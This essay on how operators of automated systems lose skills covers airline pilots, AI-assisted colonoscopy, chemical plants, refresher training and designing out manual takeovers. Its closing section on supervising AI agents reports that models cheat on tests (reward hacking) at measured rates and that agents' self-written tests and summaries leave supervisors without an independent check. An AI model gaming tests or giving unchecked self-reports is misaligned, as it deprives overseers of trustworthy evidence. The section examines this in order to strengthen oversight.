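People relearn a lost skill much faster than they learned it the first time. This helps an operator who has time to practise, but it makes skill loss hard to measure, because people start relearning during the test.

Tatel gives the example of a golfer who returns after a long break and takes ten putts. The first misses by two feet and the other nine stop within six inches of the hole. Even if all nine stop six inches away, the average miss is just under eight inches, which makes the golfer look nearly as good as before the break. But an operator who takes over from a failed system may get only the equivalent of the first putt. Similarly, the first chest compressions in CPR matter to the patient, however quickly the rescuer improves.

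Tatel used the first attempt wherever a study reported it, but many studies reported only an average across attempts. In 378 of the 1,352 results in his dissertation, people did better after the gap than before it. Most of these gaps lasted a week or less, so people may still have been learning. The other 122 were longer, and it is unlikely that so many groups improved through disuse. Relearning during the test could explain some of these results. If so, it has probably also made the measured losses too small in other studies.

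Changes of pace also distort the measurements. Someone who hurries through the second test may finish sooner but make more mistakes, so a study that records only speed would show an improvement, and one that records only accuracy would exaggerate the loss. How an operator should balance speed and accuracy depends on the process. A slow but exact correction may suit the water tank, whereas a pilot near the ground has to be both quick and exact.

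### Which tasks fade fastest

Tatel and Ackerman's review leaves out tasks that people do entirely in their heads, so it cannot give a rate of decay for diagnosis. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), an older review, covers both mental and physical tasks and combines 189 results from 53 articles. The average loss was 1.15 standard deviations for cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and 0.75 for physical ones. Accuracy fell by 1.00 standard deviations and speed by 0.32. Tatel and Ackerman's review also found a larger loss in accuracy than in speed.

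A weakness of this comparison is that it pools gaps of every length. If researchers tested cognitive tasks after longer gaps, those tasks would seem to be forgotten faster even if they were not. The mix of tasks also has a large effect on the review's figures. The average loss was 1.01 for gaps of one to seven days, but only 0.65 for gaps of one to three months. People do not recover a skill by waiting, so the studies with short gaps must have used tasks that are easier to forget. Some, for example, asked people to memorise nonsense syllables.

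Tatel repeated the older analysis on studies from the same period, but included only studies of skills that involve movement. The estimated loss of accuracy within a week fell from 1.01 to 0.13, while the estimated loss after more than a year rose from 1.27 to 2.51. Neither estimate for more than a year is reliable, because the original comes from three results and the new one from seven.

A classic flying experiment tested the same people on both kinds of task after the same gap, which avoids the problem of comparing different studies. Casner and colleagues recount that Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps they had completed, picturing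 where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

### What airline pilots keep and lose

Lowy (2011) reported in *Automation in the air dulls pilot skill* that industry and safety officials feared pilots who had lost their hands-on instincts would cause more fatal accidents. Unlike Mengelkoch's trainees, working airline pilots do not stop flying. They spend their days monitoring automation and can switch some of it off, so they may lose skill more slowly than a rate for complete disuse would suggest.

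Casner and colleagues tested this with 16 volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience, and all had practised flying on basic instruments extensively in their early training. Only two still did so at least sometimes at work. In a full simulator, the researchers took away different parts of the automation and recorded errors large enough to matter in a real flight, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

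The pilots steered well, making few more errors by hand than with the autopilot, and the difference was mostly small enough that it could have been due to chance. The main exception was the climb after an abandoned landing, when they had to do many things at once. During that climb, pilots missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

The pilots did worse at keeping track of the flight without a computer to do it for them, and worst when an instrument was faulty. The table compares some of these tasks.

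| Task without the usual automation | Errors |
|---|---|
| Holding the course on arrival, flying by basic instruments | 1 of 48 |
| Holding altitude on arrival, flying by basic instruments | 5 of 48 |
| Flying the right heading after an abandoned landing | 6 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Keeping to the assigned altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |

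Only one of the 16 pilots completed the whole exercise without a serious navigation error. Most of the navigation errors did not come from forgetting how to use the equipment. All but one pilot tuned the radio beacons correctly. But four read a lower altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. They had lost track of what had to happen next, which the flight computer normally handles.

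The researchers had also switched off the warnings that announce instrument failures. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter or the heading indicator and said so, but about a third did not visibly compare the faulty instrument with the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit. All five who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better than the rest.

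These results show weak cognitive skills, but they don't prove that the skills had decayed. Nobody had given the same pilots the same tests ten years earlier, and three of the 16 did not report much early training in puzzling readings, so some may never have been good at diagnosing them. Casner and colleagues suspect that disuse played a part, because pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). They suggest that pilots who follow the flight in their heads while the computer navigates get some practice that the others miss. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the study had only 16 pilots and did not control whose thoughts wandered. Pilots who find navigation hard might also be more inclined to leave it to the computer.

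### Recent practice counts for more than long experience

Larger studies with harder steering tests found that even a pilot with 15,000 hours can lose hand-flying skill after a few months on autopilot.

Ebbatson tested 66 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator with one engine shut down. They had to approach a runway through cloud in a crosswind, without autopilot or guidance, and then abandon the landing. All had just passed a routine licence check. Examiners nevertheless rated 22% of them as notably weaker than desirable, though still tolerable. Total flying hours had no detectable relation to any measure of performance, but the number of approaches flown by hand in the previous month was related to performance, particularly to how steadily the pilot held the airspeed (a correlation of 0.44).

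Ebbatson compared recent practice with 74 measures, so about four would probably have shown a relation by chance. Twelve did, and all twelve favoured the pilots with more practice. The measures overlap, so these twelve results are not independent evidence, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. A harder objection is that skilled pilots may fly by hand more often because they enjoy it, in which case skill would lead to practice instead of the other way round.

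Differences in work schedules partly answer this, since long-haul pilots get few landings whether or not they enjoy them. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The airline chose nearly all of them at random and put the test on their work schedule, so the study did not attract only confident pilots. The captains had over four times as many career flying hours but had made only 3.4 landings in the past month, compared with 16.6 for the first officers. In a hand-flown approach, seven of the captains (26%) and two of the first officers (7%) strayed outside the limits for keeping a licence.

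The captains were also 20 years older on average, flew a much heavier aircraft and had spent their latest simulator sessions more on decisions than on handling, any of which could have contributed. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) separated some of these factors in *Flying the Needles* by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups: captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet predicted performance better than anything else, and recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school. Seniority is therefore an unlikely explanation for the captains' poor results, but the difference between aircraft remains a possible one.

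*Stirring the Pot*, a follow-up on these pilots, examined how they moved the control stick. Pilots who mostly corrected in one direction at a time stayed closer to the ideal path. The link between recent practice and skill was again clearest among long-haul pilots.

These studies are consistent with Casner's finding that hand-flying skills last. Rusty handling is good enough for an ordinary arrival in a 747 but not for an approach on one engine in a crosswind. An operator who does well on a routine manual test may therefore still be unready for the kind of failure that requires them to take over.

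Pilots are unreliable judges of how much skill they have lost. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% thought automation had weakened their flying. But in a study reported in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots believed they were still highly skilled, while their performance on five basic manoeuvres fell below the standard for a US airline licence. They flew these manoeuvres without a briefing, which may partly explain the poor results, but pilots get no briefing before a real failure either.

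Some evidence does not show this decline. Puentes, in *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, compared incident reports of unstable hand-flown approaches from pilots of traditional and highly automated aircraft and found no significant difference. But the reports were voluntary and left out successful landings, so they cannot show what share of each group's hand-flown approaches became unstable. This makes them weaker evidence than the simulator tests.

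### Colonoscopy without the AI

In medicine, an operator can lose skill at spotting signs of disease. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can now examine the same video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at several medical centres who had begun using such a program but still did some examinations without it. According to Gan and Gan's summary of the study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they examined without AI afterwards.

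That is six fewer patients in every hundred, or about a fifth of those in whom doctors had previously found a growth. The result is important because it measures unaided performance in real patients after routine use of a system, whereas the studies of pilots measured it in simulators.

The fall in adenoma detection does not prove that the doctors lost skill. Gan and Gan point out that the study was observational, so changes in the doctors' effort, the mix of patients or other conditions could have contributed. For example, the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have been healthier than those examined before it. Suppose, using invented figures, that doctors find adenomas in 35% of older patients and 15% of younger ones. The share of older patients would have to drop from 67% to 37% to produce the whole fall with no change in skill. A shift that large should be easy to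 see in the records, but a smaller one could still explain part of the fall.

Reduced effort is harder to rule out. A doctor who is used to the program's marks may search less actively when they are missing, much as complacent operators stop looking at gauges. This could lower the detection rate within weeks without any loss in the doctor's ability to recognise a growth. A reminder or a few days of working without AI might restore the habit of searching, while a lost ability would take longer to rebuild.

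The detection rate also cannot show whether the doctors' sensitivity changed or only their readiness to remove doubtful spots. To separate the two, researchers could show doctors recorded examinations with known findings and count missed growths and false alarms. They would also need a comparison group of doctors who had not used AI in the same period, because other changes at the hospitals would affect both groups.

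Despite these doubts, a hospital has good reason to act on the study. If the fall is real, it harms patients whether the cause is lost skill or reduced effort, and the AI will not be available for every examination.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night when ice blocked its airspeed tubes over the Atlantic. The autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected. The aircraft could still fly normally, and the procedure for unreliable airspeed would have kept it safe. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed and lost speed until it stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died.

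The missing information and the poor handling made each other worse. Without airspeed readings they trusted, the pilots had trouble seeing that the climb was slowing the aircraft, and the climb gave them more abnormal readings to explain. The stall warning then added to the confusion. When the measured speed became extremely low, the aircraft's computers rejected the data behind the warning, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the data became valid again and the warning came back.

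Casner's simulator test included a similar failure, in which every airspeed display was wrong in the same way. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. So a lack of independent speed information can bring even very experienced pilots close to a stall. The test pilots responded better than the crew of Flight 447, since 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first warning, though only five added power. But they knew they were in a simulator study, which surely helped.

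Haslbeck and colleagues cite Flight 447 as a prominent sign of poor manual flying skill. It is less clearly a case of skill decay, because the French accident investigators found that the two copilots flying when the autopilot disconnected had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. Flying by hand in the thin air at that height requires gentler control inputs than near the ground.

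### Skills never formed

Most of the reassuring evidence about manual skills comes from people who had already learned them well before automation took over. Casner and colleagues studied pilots who had learned to fly by hand before relying on automation, and warn that their findings may not hold if airlines cut back on early training in basic flying. A pilot who moves to a highly automated aircraft straight after a short training course has less skill to retain.

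The difference might be hard to see on a first attempt. According to Tatel's line for accuracy, people lose everything they gained in training after about 16 months. They would then perform no better than people who had never learned the task, but they would relearn it faster. Experienced operators have also practised far more than a typical experiment requires, and extra practice makes a skill last longer. A former manual operator who has watched screens for ten years is therefore probably a better backup than a newcomer, though perhaps only after an hour of practice that there would be no time for in a real failure.

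Recent practice had the stronger effect on Ebbatson's pilots, but those who had spent more of their careers on older, manually flown airliners also moved the controls more economically during the abandoned landing. They seemed to anticipate the control inputs required. Some younger pilots had similar experience because they had started out flying old aircraft for small airlines or freight carriers. As operators retire those aircraft, pilots lose this way of gaining experience.

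A plant can lose its former manual operators without anyone noticing. If a control room automates its process today, and each year a tenth of its manually trained staff leave and are replaced by people who have never run the process by hand, fewer than half of the operators will have manual experience after seven years, and about one in eight after twenty. Output need not fall in that time, since the automation does the work. If managers look for decay by comparing each operator's test scores with earlier ones, the newcomers may even look better than the veterans, because low scores have less room to fall.

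Software teams could lose experience in the same way, as people who learned to program with AI help take over checking AI-written code.

Replacing the missing experience takes time, so an organisation has to begin before it runs short. Gan and Gan calculate that if staff lose 10% of their checking ability each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, the organisation must start with 37% more ability than it needs. The extra covers three rounds of loss before the training takes effect (1/0.9³ is 1.37). A plant that waits until its last manual operators retire also loses the people best able to teach the others.

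## Keeping operators in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if the owners found that idea laughable. Organisations now use both, along with cheaper methods such as half-hour refreshers and written exercises. These methods preserve different abilities. For example, an operator who controls the water tank by hand every day gets no practice at working out why a sensor has failed.

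### Running the process by hand

Operators who run the system manually during normal service practise their control skills and have to follow the process closely. This needs little extra labour because they are already on duty. Fifteen minutes in each of 200 shifts a year gives 50 hours of practice, which would be expensive to provide in a simulator.

The best evidence for regular manual practice comes from the airline studies described earlier, in which pilots who had recently flown more by hand performed better. But the studies did not randomly assign pilots to fly more by hand, so other differences between the pilots could explain part of the result. A trial that randomly assigned pilots to extra manual flying would show how much of the difference comes from practice.

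Pilots who want to practise flying manually can't always do so. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines. Most favoured manual flying on passenger flights, but respondents commented that many airlines discourage or forbid it. Pilots also hold back because flight data monitoring software flags any departure from normal limits, and they don't want to look like bad pilots. Less experienced pilots tend to practise least. The survey is small, and 30% of respondents said they knew little about their own pilots' manual proficiency, so it is better evidence of what keeps pilots from practising than of how well they fly manually. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European regulator, makes recommendations that airlines don't have to follow.

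An airline could remove one obstacle by letting pilots declare a practice approach in advance. An analyst who saw a small deviation would then know it came from practice.

### Handing work back on a schedule

The system can also return a task to the operator at set times, so that practice doesn't depend on the operator's enthusiasm. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tried this with a flight task like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment. Partway through, some participants had to watch the engine gauges themselves for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they caught more of its failures than participants who had not taken the task back. The experiment shows a benefit for attention within a single day, and the practice should also help preserve skill over months, though the experiment does not show this.

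Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail artificially often to keep the operator alert, because the operator would then stop trusting it. A scheduled return of the task to the operator should therefore be announced openly, and the operator should be able to postpone it at a bad moment. It should also return the whole task. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

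Scheduled returns to manual work suit continuous tasks, such as steering or reviewing documents. They provide much less practice at diagnosing rare faults. If a plant has one fault a week and its diagnostic aid gives no diagnosis for one fault in ten, the staff get about five practice diagnoses a year, or one each for a team of five. The rest of their practice has to come from exercises.

### Simple and realistic simulators

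A simulator that teaches the basic behaviour of a process can be very primitive. For the water tank, a laptop only has to repeat one calculation every second:

$$h_{t+1}=h_t+\frac{q_{\text{in}}(t-d)-q_{\text{out}}(t)}{A}$$

Here h is the water level, the two q's are the flows in and out per second, A is the area of the tank's floor, and d is the delay in seconds before a change at the valve reaches the tank. With no delay, almost anyone can bring the tank to a new level. With a 30-second delay, beginners overshoot, but they can do so twenty times in an afternoon without spilling anything, and they learn to make one adjustment and wait.

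Training fast and accurate reactions requires a realistic simulator, with the right forces, timing and displays. Bainbridge regarded this as a necessary expense wherever operators need such reactions. Operators can use the simulator to drill a few manual responses thoroughly enough to give themselves time to work out what has happened. For example, pilots memorise a nose angle and engine power setting to use when airspeed readings are unreliable.

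A realistic appearance matters less in training for diagnosis and planning. Klostermann, Conein and colleagues (2022) reviewed 58 studies in *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* and found that physical resemblance to the real equipment had less influence on how well people retained complex cognitive skills. Trainees needed cognitive fidelity, meaning that the exercise makes them think about the task as they would at work. A paper drawing of the plant can provide this if it comes with good questions.

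*Durch Auffrischung zum Kompetenzerhalt!* (Vogel, Gabriel and Kluge, 2025) describes a trial of a simulator refresher at the chemical company Merck. Trainee chemical technicians wore virtual-reality headsets and operated a copy of a real reactor. In one emergency, a container overheated and the trainee had two minutes to prevent an explosion. Some trainees repeated the emergency stage about three weeks after the initial training. When all the trainees faced the emergency again nearly three weeks later, those who had repeated the stage solved it in 16.4 seconds on average, compared with 38.3 seconds for the rest.

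Only 24 trainees completed the trial, and both groups' average times were well within the two minutes. But times varied far more in the group without a refresher, so the refresher may have helped mainly by preventing very slow responses. The refresher made no detectable difference to results on a written knowledge test, or to performance in a later stage that it had not covered. A journal article on the same trial, Vogel, Conein and colleagues' *What should I do now?* (2025), lists fewer errors among the benefits, but according to the longer report, the difference in errors could have been due to chance.

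Even an excellent simulator doesn't reproduce every condition of a flight. Halldale reports that Sunjoo Advani, who presented the airline survey, considers simulators forgiving and says they lack the fatigue, changing traffic and real surprise of a flight. Simulator sessions should therefore include failures at unexpected moments, although pilots in a simulator always expect something to go wrong. Advani also described a senior examiner who had trouble flying straight and level after switching off the automation.

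### Half an hour of refreshing

Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank, psychologists at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, have compared refresher methods directly. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018), they report three experiments with 80 engineering students each. The students spent two hours learning to start up a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. They had to carry out 13 steps in the right order and at the right times, within three or four minutes. Start-up suits this research because operators of automated plants seldom do it.

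A week later, a quarter of the students practised the start-up four times with the manual beside them. Another quarter took a skill test in which they started up the plant once and were told that a small town's water supply depended on it. A third group did not run the plant but did mental rehearsal exercises, such as putting the steps in order, finding mistakes in a faulty procedure and labelling the valves. Each refresher took about half an hour. The remaining students had none. The following week everyone started up the plant without help, and the researchers scored the first attempt.

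The table shows the mistakes people made, as a share of the mistakes possible.

| Start-up task | Practice | Skill test | Mental rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed sequence | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Later steps depend on a temperature | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two sequences at once | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

Practice roughly halved the mistakes in all three tasks. The skill test and mental rehearsal helped less and barely reduced mistakes in the temperature-dependent task. Even the practice groups made more mistakes than they had on their best attempt at the end of training.

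A few mistakes can ruin a start-up, so the effect on output was larger. In the task with two sequences, students without a refresher produced 490 litres of gas after training but 44 two weeks later, whereas those who had practised still produced 294. In the temperature-dependent task, those who had only rehearsed mentally produced less than a litre on average, compared with 160 for those who had taken the skill test and 106 for those who had practised. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. So a skill test can be worthwhile even when it doesn't reduce mistakes much.

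Refreshers also affected monitoring. The students had to check the level in another tank every 50 seconds while starting up the plant. In the fixed-sequence task, those who had practised made an average of 1.2 of the three checks, and those without a refresher made 0.3. A person struggling to remember the next step has little attention left to check an independent gauge.

The group without a refresher also spent half an hour less on the task, so some of the refreshers' advantage may come from extra time of any kind. Extra time can't explain why practice worked better than the other two methods. A greater limitation is that all the students were beginners and the gaps lasted only weeks. Frank and Kluge say their results do not carry over to gaps of months or years.

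*Counteracting skill decay* (2014), an earlier paper from the same research programme, helps explain when mental rehearsal is useful. In one experiment with 68 people, both practice and a demonstration preserved performance. In another of the same size, mental rehearsal and a written test preserved knowledge of the procedure, but people still became moderately worse at carrying it out. Mental rehearsal therefore suits an operator who needs to remember the steps, and it requires only a computer or paper. An operator who has to carry out the steps under time pressure should practise them.

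### How long a refresher lasts

The interval between refreshers depends on how far above the required standard the operator starts and how fast the skill fades. Suppose that a skill halves over a fixed period H. If S is the operator's level after training and R is the level the job requires, both measured from the level of an untrained person, the operator falls below the standard after a time

$$T=H\log_2\frac{S}{R}$$

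The average half-life for accuracy in the review discussed earlier was 6.5 months. At that rate, an operator trained to 25% above the requirement needs a refresher after about 2 months, one trained to 50% above after nearly 4, and one trained to twice the requirement after 6.5. Training that stops as soon as the operator passes leaves no margin for forgetting. Practice beyond that point is called overlearning. It has diminishing returns in this model, since training to four times the requirement would postpone the refresher only to 13 months.

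In the model, overlearning leaves the half-life unchanged, which is probably too pessimistic. A review of retention research by the US research organisation MITRE (2021) describes a 1962 experiment in which people who had learned a difficult tracking task kept nearly all their skill for up to 14 months. The experimenters concluded that retention depended on how good people were at the end of training, not on the type of training. Employers shouldn't expect every skill to last as well, because skill at continuous tracking tends to fade more slowly than skill at a long procedure.

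Spreading practice over several sessions, or spacing, can lengthen the half-life. Klostermann and colleagues report that people who learned a complex cognitive skill in spaced sessions lost very little of it over long gaps. Spacing made no difference in the 1962 experiment, but that comparison came only a week after training, when there was little forgetting to prevent. If each refresher made the half-life 50% longer (an invented figure), an operator who always returned to 50% above the requirement could wait 4 months for the first refresher, another 6 for the second and another 9 for the third. It makes sense to start with frequent refreshers and lengthen the interval as long as operators keep passing an unannounced first attempt.

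Short sessions are easier to fit into shift work, but they still get delayed. The chemical company Covestro designed three half-hour team exercises for operators to do on shift, a week apart. The dates Vogel and colleagues give show that one team waited almost eleven weeks between the first and second. Shift schedules also prevented the researchers from having a comparison group, so the trial is better evidence of whether such sessions are practical than of whether they preserve skill.

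Operators can prepare for a planned start-up on the day itself, however long ago they last did one. Regular refreshers are most valuable for tasks that operators may have to do without warning.

### Faults that nobody can rehearse

Trainers can simulate only the faults they have thought of. Even when they can predict a fault, they may not know how the plant would behave if nobody has seen it happen. Operators would then be training on the designer's guess about the plant's behavior. Bainbridge concluded that training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

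Fault-finding exercises can keep operators in practice cheaply. For some faults, a picture of the control panel is enough, provided that the settled readings identify the fault and operators would have time to wait for them. If operators must identify the fault from how the readings change, the exercise needs a simulator that shows those changes over time. But learning to recognise a set of known faults does not prepare operators for an unknown one, or teach them to choose a remedy. The trainer should therefore use faults that the trainees have never seen and ask them to explain each step of their search.

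One general strategy is to repeatedly halve the part of the plant that could contain the fault. Suppose water flows through eight sections of pipe to a tank, and too little arrives. An operator who checks one section at a time needs more than four checks on average to find the bad one. Measuring the flow halfway along shows which half contains the fault, and two more such measurements narrow it to one section. The operator doesn't need a list of possible faults, so the method works even if nobody has recorded the cause before. It assumes a single fault and trustworthy flow meters. Comparing inflow with outflow, as described earlier, is another strategy that doesn't need a list of faults.

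Experiments support teaching people how a system works. In the studies that Klostermann and colleagues reviewed, repetitive drill helped people retain a task but did not help them in new situations. Training about how the parts of a system affect one another helped with both, as did training that let people make errors and see the consequences. This kind of training could overwhelm beginners, so they should learn the basic procedures first. Teams also need varied practice. In one study, the teams that performed best after a period without practice were those whose trainers had deliberately disrupted their usual ways of coordinating.

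Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. Procedures are still useful, because they save operators under stress from working out a known problem again. Operators also need to practise recognising when a procedure doesn't fit.

### Working knowledge of the plant

Operators learn much of what helps them diagnose faults through ordinary contact with the equipment. Vogel and colleagues summarise earlier research at German chemical plants, which attributed the loss of skill mainly to a decline in such contact. Experienced workers had learned from what they could see, hear and touch at the plant. Younger workers, who spent more time at screens, often had little chance to learn this way.

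Inspection rounds give operators back some of the practice they lose to automation. By reading the glass tube on a tank, listening to the pump and feeling whether a pipe is warm, operators learn what normal conditions are like away from the screen. They can also check the instruments. The round is more useful if the operator predicts each reading beforehand and investigates any reading that differs from the prediction.

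Operators learn what is inside the equipment and how it fails by doing maintenance, but the work is risky when the task is rare. Klostermann and colleagues describe workers at a US refinery who relied on a single closed valve to isolate two vessels while preparing them for an infrequent maintenance job. The valve leaked, and nobody noticed the signs of the leak in the control system. An operator suffered second-degree burns in the fire that followed. Operators who want to learn from rare maintenance tasks should therefore do them alongside someone who knows them well.

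Start-ups let operators see the whole plant pass through conditions that automatic control normally hides. If a plant starts up once a year and has five shift teams, each team gets one start-up every five years. Managers can spread the experience by inviting people from other shifts to watch and explain what will happen next. In the studies Klostermann and colleagues reviewed, people who taught a task retained more of it, so the most experienced operator benefits too.

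Incident reviews preserve knowledge that one person is unlikely to gather in a career. Before Hurricane Harvey reached a US chemical plant in 2017, the staff prepared for flooding, but none of the experienced operators could remember how severe past floods had been. The plant lost the cooling for unstable chemicals, which then decomposed and burned. In a useful review, operators see the readings in their original order and make a decision before learning the outcome, because knowing the outcome would show them which reading mattered.

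Rotation gives operators longer spells of manual work. *Flying the Needles* recommends that long-haul pilots also fly short-haul routes, or move between the two more often, because short-haul pilots get many more landings. The recommendation is based on a comparison of pilots on different fleets, none of whom rotated. A pilot who rotates may need training on another aircraft, and a plant operator has to learn another site's equipment. Rotation works only while manual sites exist. A company that automates its last manual site has to build a training rig or keep part of a plant in manual operation.

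### The case against practising on the live process

Practice on a working plant can cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. An operator at the real tank may spill water or ruin a batch, and even a competent operator usually runs the process less efficiently than the controller. On an airliner, the passengers share the risk. Managers can reasonably ask why they should accept a definite loss now so that operators can better handle a failure that may never happen.

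The answer depends on how often operators have to take over. Suppose that a plant holds 50 practice sessions a year and that one in 5,000 causes a spill, so practice causes 0.01 spills a year. Suppose also that practice reduces the chance of a botched takeover from 30% to 10%. If a real takeover happens once every five years, practice prevents 0.04 botched takeovers a year, and if each is about as bad as a practice spill, the sessions are clearly worthwhile. If a takeover happens once in fifty years, they prevent only 0.004, and practice does more harm than good unless a botched takeover is at least two and a half times as bad as a spill. (All these figures are invented, and they leave out lost production.)

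The more reliable a system is, the weaker the case for practising on the system itself. Operators still need practice, since they get none from real failures, but more of it should take place in simulators. This gives a practical meaning to Bainbridge's remark that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training.

Managers can make live practice much safer than a real takeover by choosing a quiet period, keeping the process far from its limits, having a colleague watch, and leaving the automatic protection on. A pilot can fly by hand in clear weather with little traffic, and return control to the autopilot if the workload rises. But these conditions give pilots only easy practice, so they need the simulator for hard cases and the real aircraft for regular handling.

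Some operators will practise whether or not managers approve. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators switching the process to manual. A planned session with a colleague watching is better than unapproved practice.

### Designing out the takeover

The alternative is to build a system that never needs anyone to take over. Advocates of training usually give this option too little weight. Students in Frank and Kluge's experiments forgot much of a start-up procedure within two weeks, and no refresher fully preserved what they had learned. A valve that closes automatically when the tank is too full doesn't depend on an operator's memory. An organisation should therefore consider whether it can remove the emergency task before training people for it.

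Where stopping is safe and causes little disruption, the system should stop itself, as Bainbridge advised. A factory robot can cut its motor power, and a software team whose automated code checker is unavailable can hold back its changes until the checker returns. Automatic stops can also prevent bad decisions. If the controls of the ruptured pipeline in Michigan had blocked a restart of the pumps until somebody inspected the line, the operators could not have forced out more oil. But the same rule would have interrupted deliveries after every harmless column separation, and owners may come under pressure to bypass a device that often stops production unnecessarily.

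If a failure develops within seconds, as in Bainbridge's example of a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, the response must be automatic even if it is expensive. If the response requires more actions than a person can complete in time, the system should carry out the most urgent ones and leave the rest to a highly practised operator. If no reliable automatic response exists and the harm would be unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the process. Assigning a person to monitor it does not change this, because that person would have no time to act.

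People still have to test automatic protection, as the disabled switch at Buncefield showed, and judge whether it is safe to restart after a stop. Every automatic stop also leads to a start-up, the kind of rare procedure that Kluge and Frank's students quickly forgot.

Stopping the main process may not end the danger. A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel still gives off about 6% of its full-power heat immediately afterwards and more than 1% an hour later. The reactor at Three Mile Island had already shut down automatically when its core overheated. Operators may therefore have to manage cooling for days after an automatic shutdown.

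Some systems cannot simply stop. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. A ship without power and steering might drift safely in open water, but in a narrow channel it will run aground. Shutting down a power grid causes the blackout its operators are trying to prevent, and a patient on a ventilator needs the next breath within minutes. Better automation can make takeovers rarer in all these cases, for example by switching to a backup controller. But if the backup fails or relies on the same false reading, somebody has to keep the process going.

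## Supervising AI systems that report on themselves

An operator who doubts the water tank's screen can walk over and look at the glass tube, which works without the controller. Someone supervising an AI agent often has no such independent check. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. It does the work, summarises it, and often writes the tests that should show whether the work is correct. A supervisor who reads only the summary and the test results gets all their information from the system they are supposed to check.

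Supervisors also have little time to look further. In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote to the prime minister about the automation of AI research, according to the business news site Inc. Russia. AISI reported that the average OpenAI researcher was directing nearly six eight-hour days' worth of agent work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. Much of the letter's data comes from the developers' own estimates, but if this figure is right, a researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. AISI warned that companies whose AI produces more than people can check will have to hand the checking to other AI systems.

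### One software change

Suppose an online shop wants to stop customers from using a discount code twice, and an engineer gives the job to an agent. The agent edits three files, adds six tests and runs them. It reports that each code now works only once and that all tests pass. But it took "twice" to mean twice in the same order, so a customer can reuse the code in a later order. The engineer could look at several kinds of evidence.

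| Evidence | Independent of the agent's mistake? |
|---|---|
| The agent's summary | No |
| Its plan and written reasoning | No |
| The six new tests | No, they use the same reading of "twice" |
| A second AI's review | Partly, depending on what the two models share |
| The list of changed lines from the version-control software | Yes, but someone has to judge whether the changes are right |
| Older tests written by colleagues | Yes, if the agent can't edit them, but they may not cover discounts |
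| The test server's log | Yes, but only on whether the tests ran and passed |
| The shop's payment records | Yes, but only after the release |

The new tests can still catch a slip such as a misspelled name, because the computer actually runs them. But they can't catch the agent's misreading of the job, because the agent based both the code and the tests on it.

The list of changed lines is raw data. An engineer who reads it might notice that the new code never looks up a customer's earlier orders, but noticing this takes time and a good knowledge of the program. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites a study in which experienced developers took shortcuts instead. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

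A model rewarded in training for passing tests can also learn to pass them without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports results from 25 scenarios devised by the security startup Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, while models from several other companies had rates in double figures. Even at 0.8%, a model has a 33% chance of cheating at least once in 50 independent opportunities, and at 4.1% the chance is 88%. Ordinary work may offer fewer temptations to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do.

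### Written reasoning

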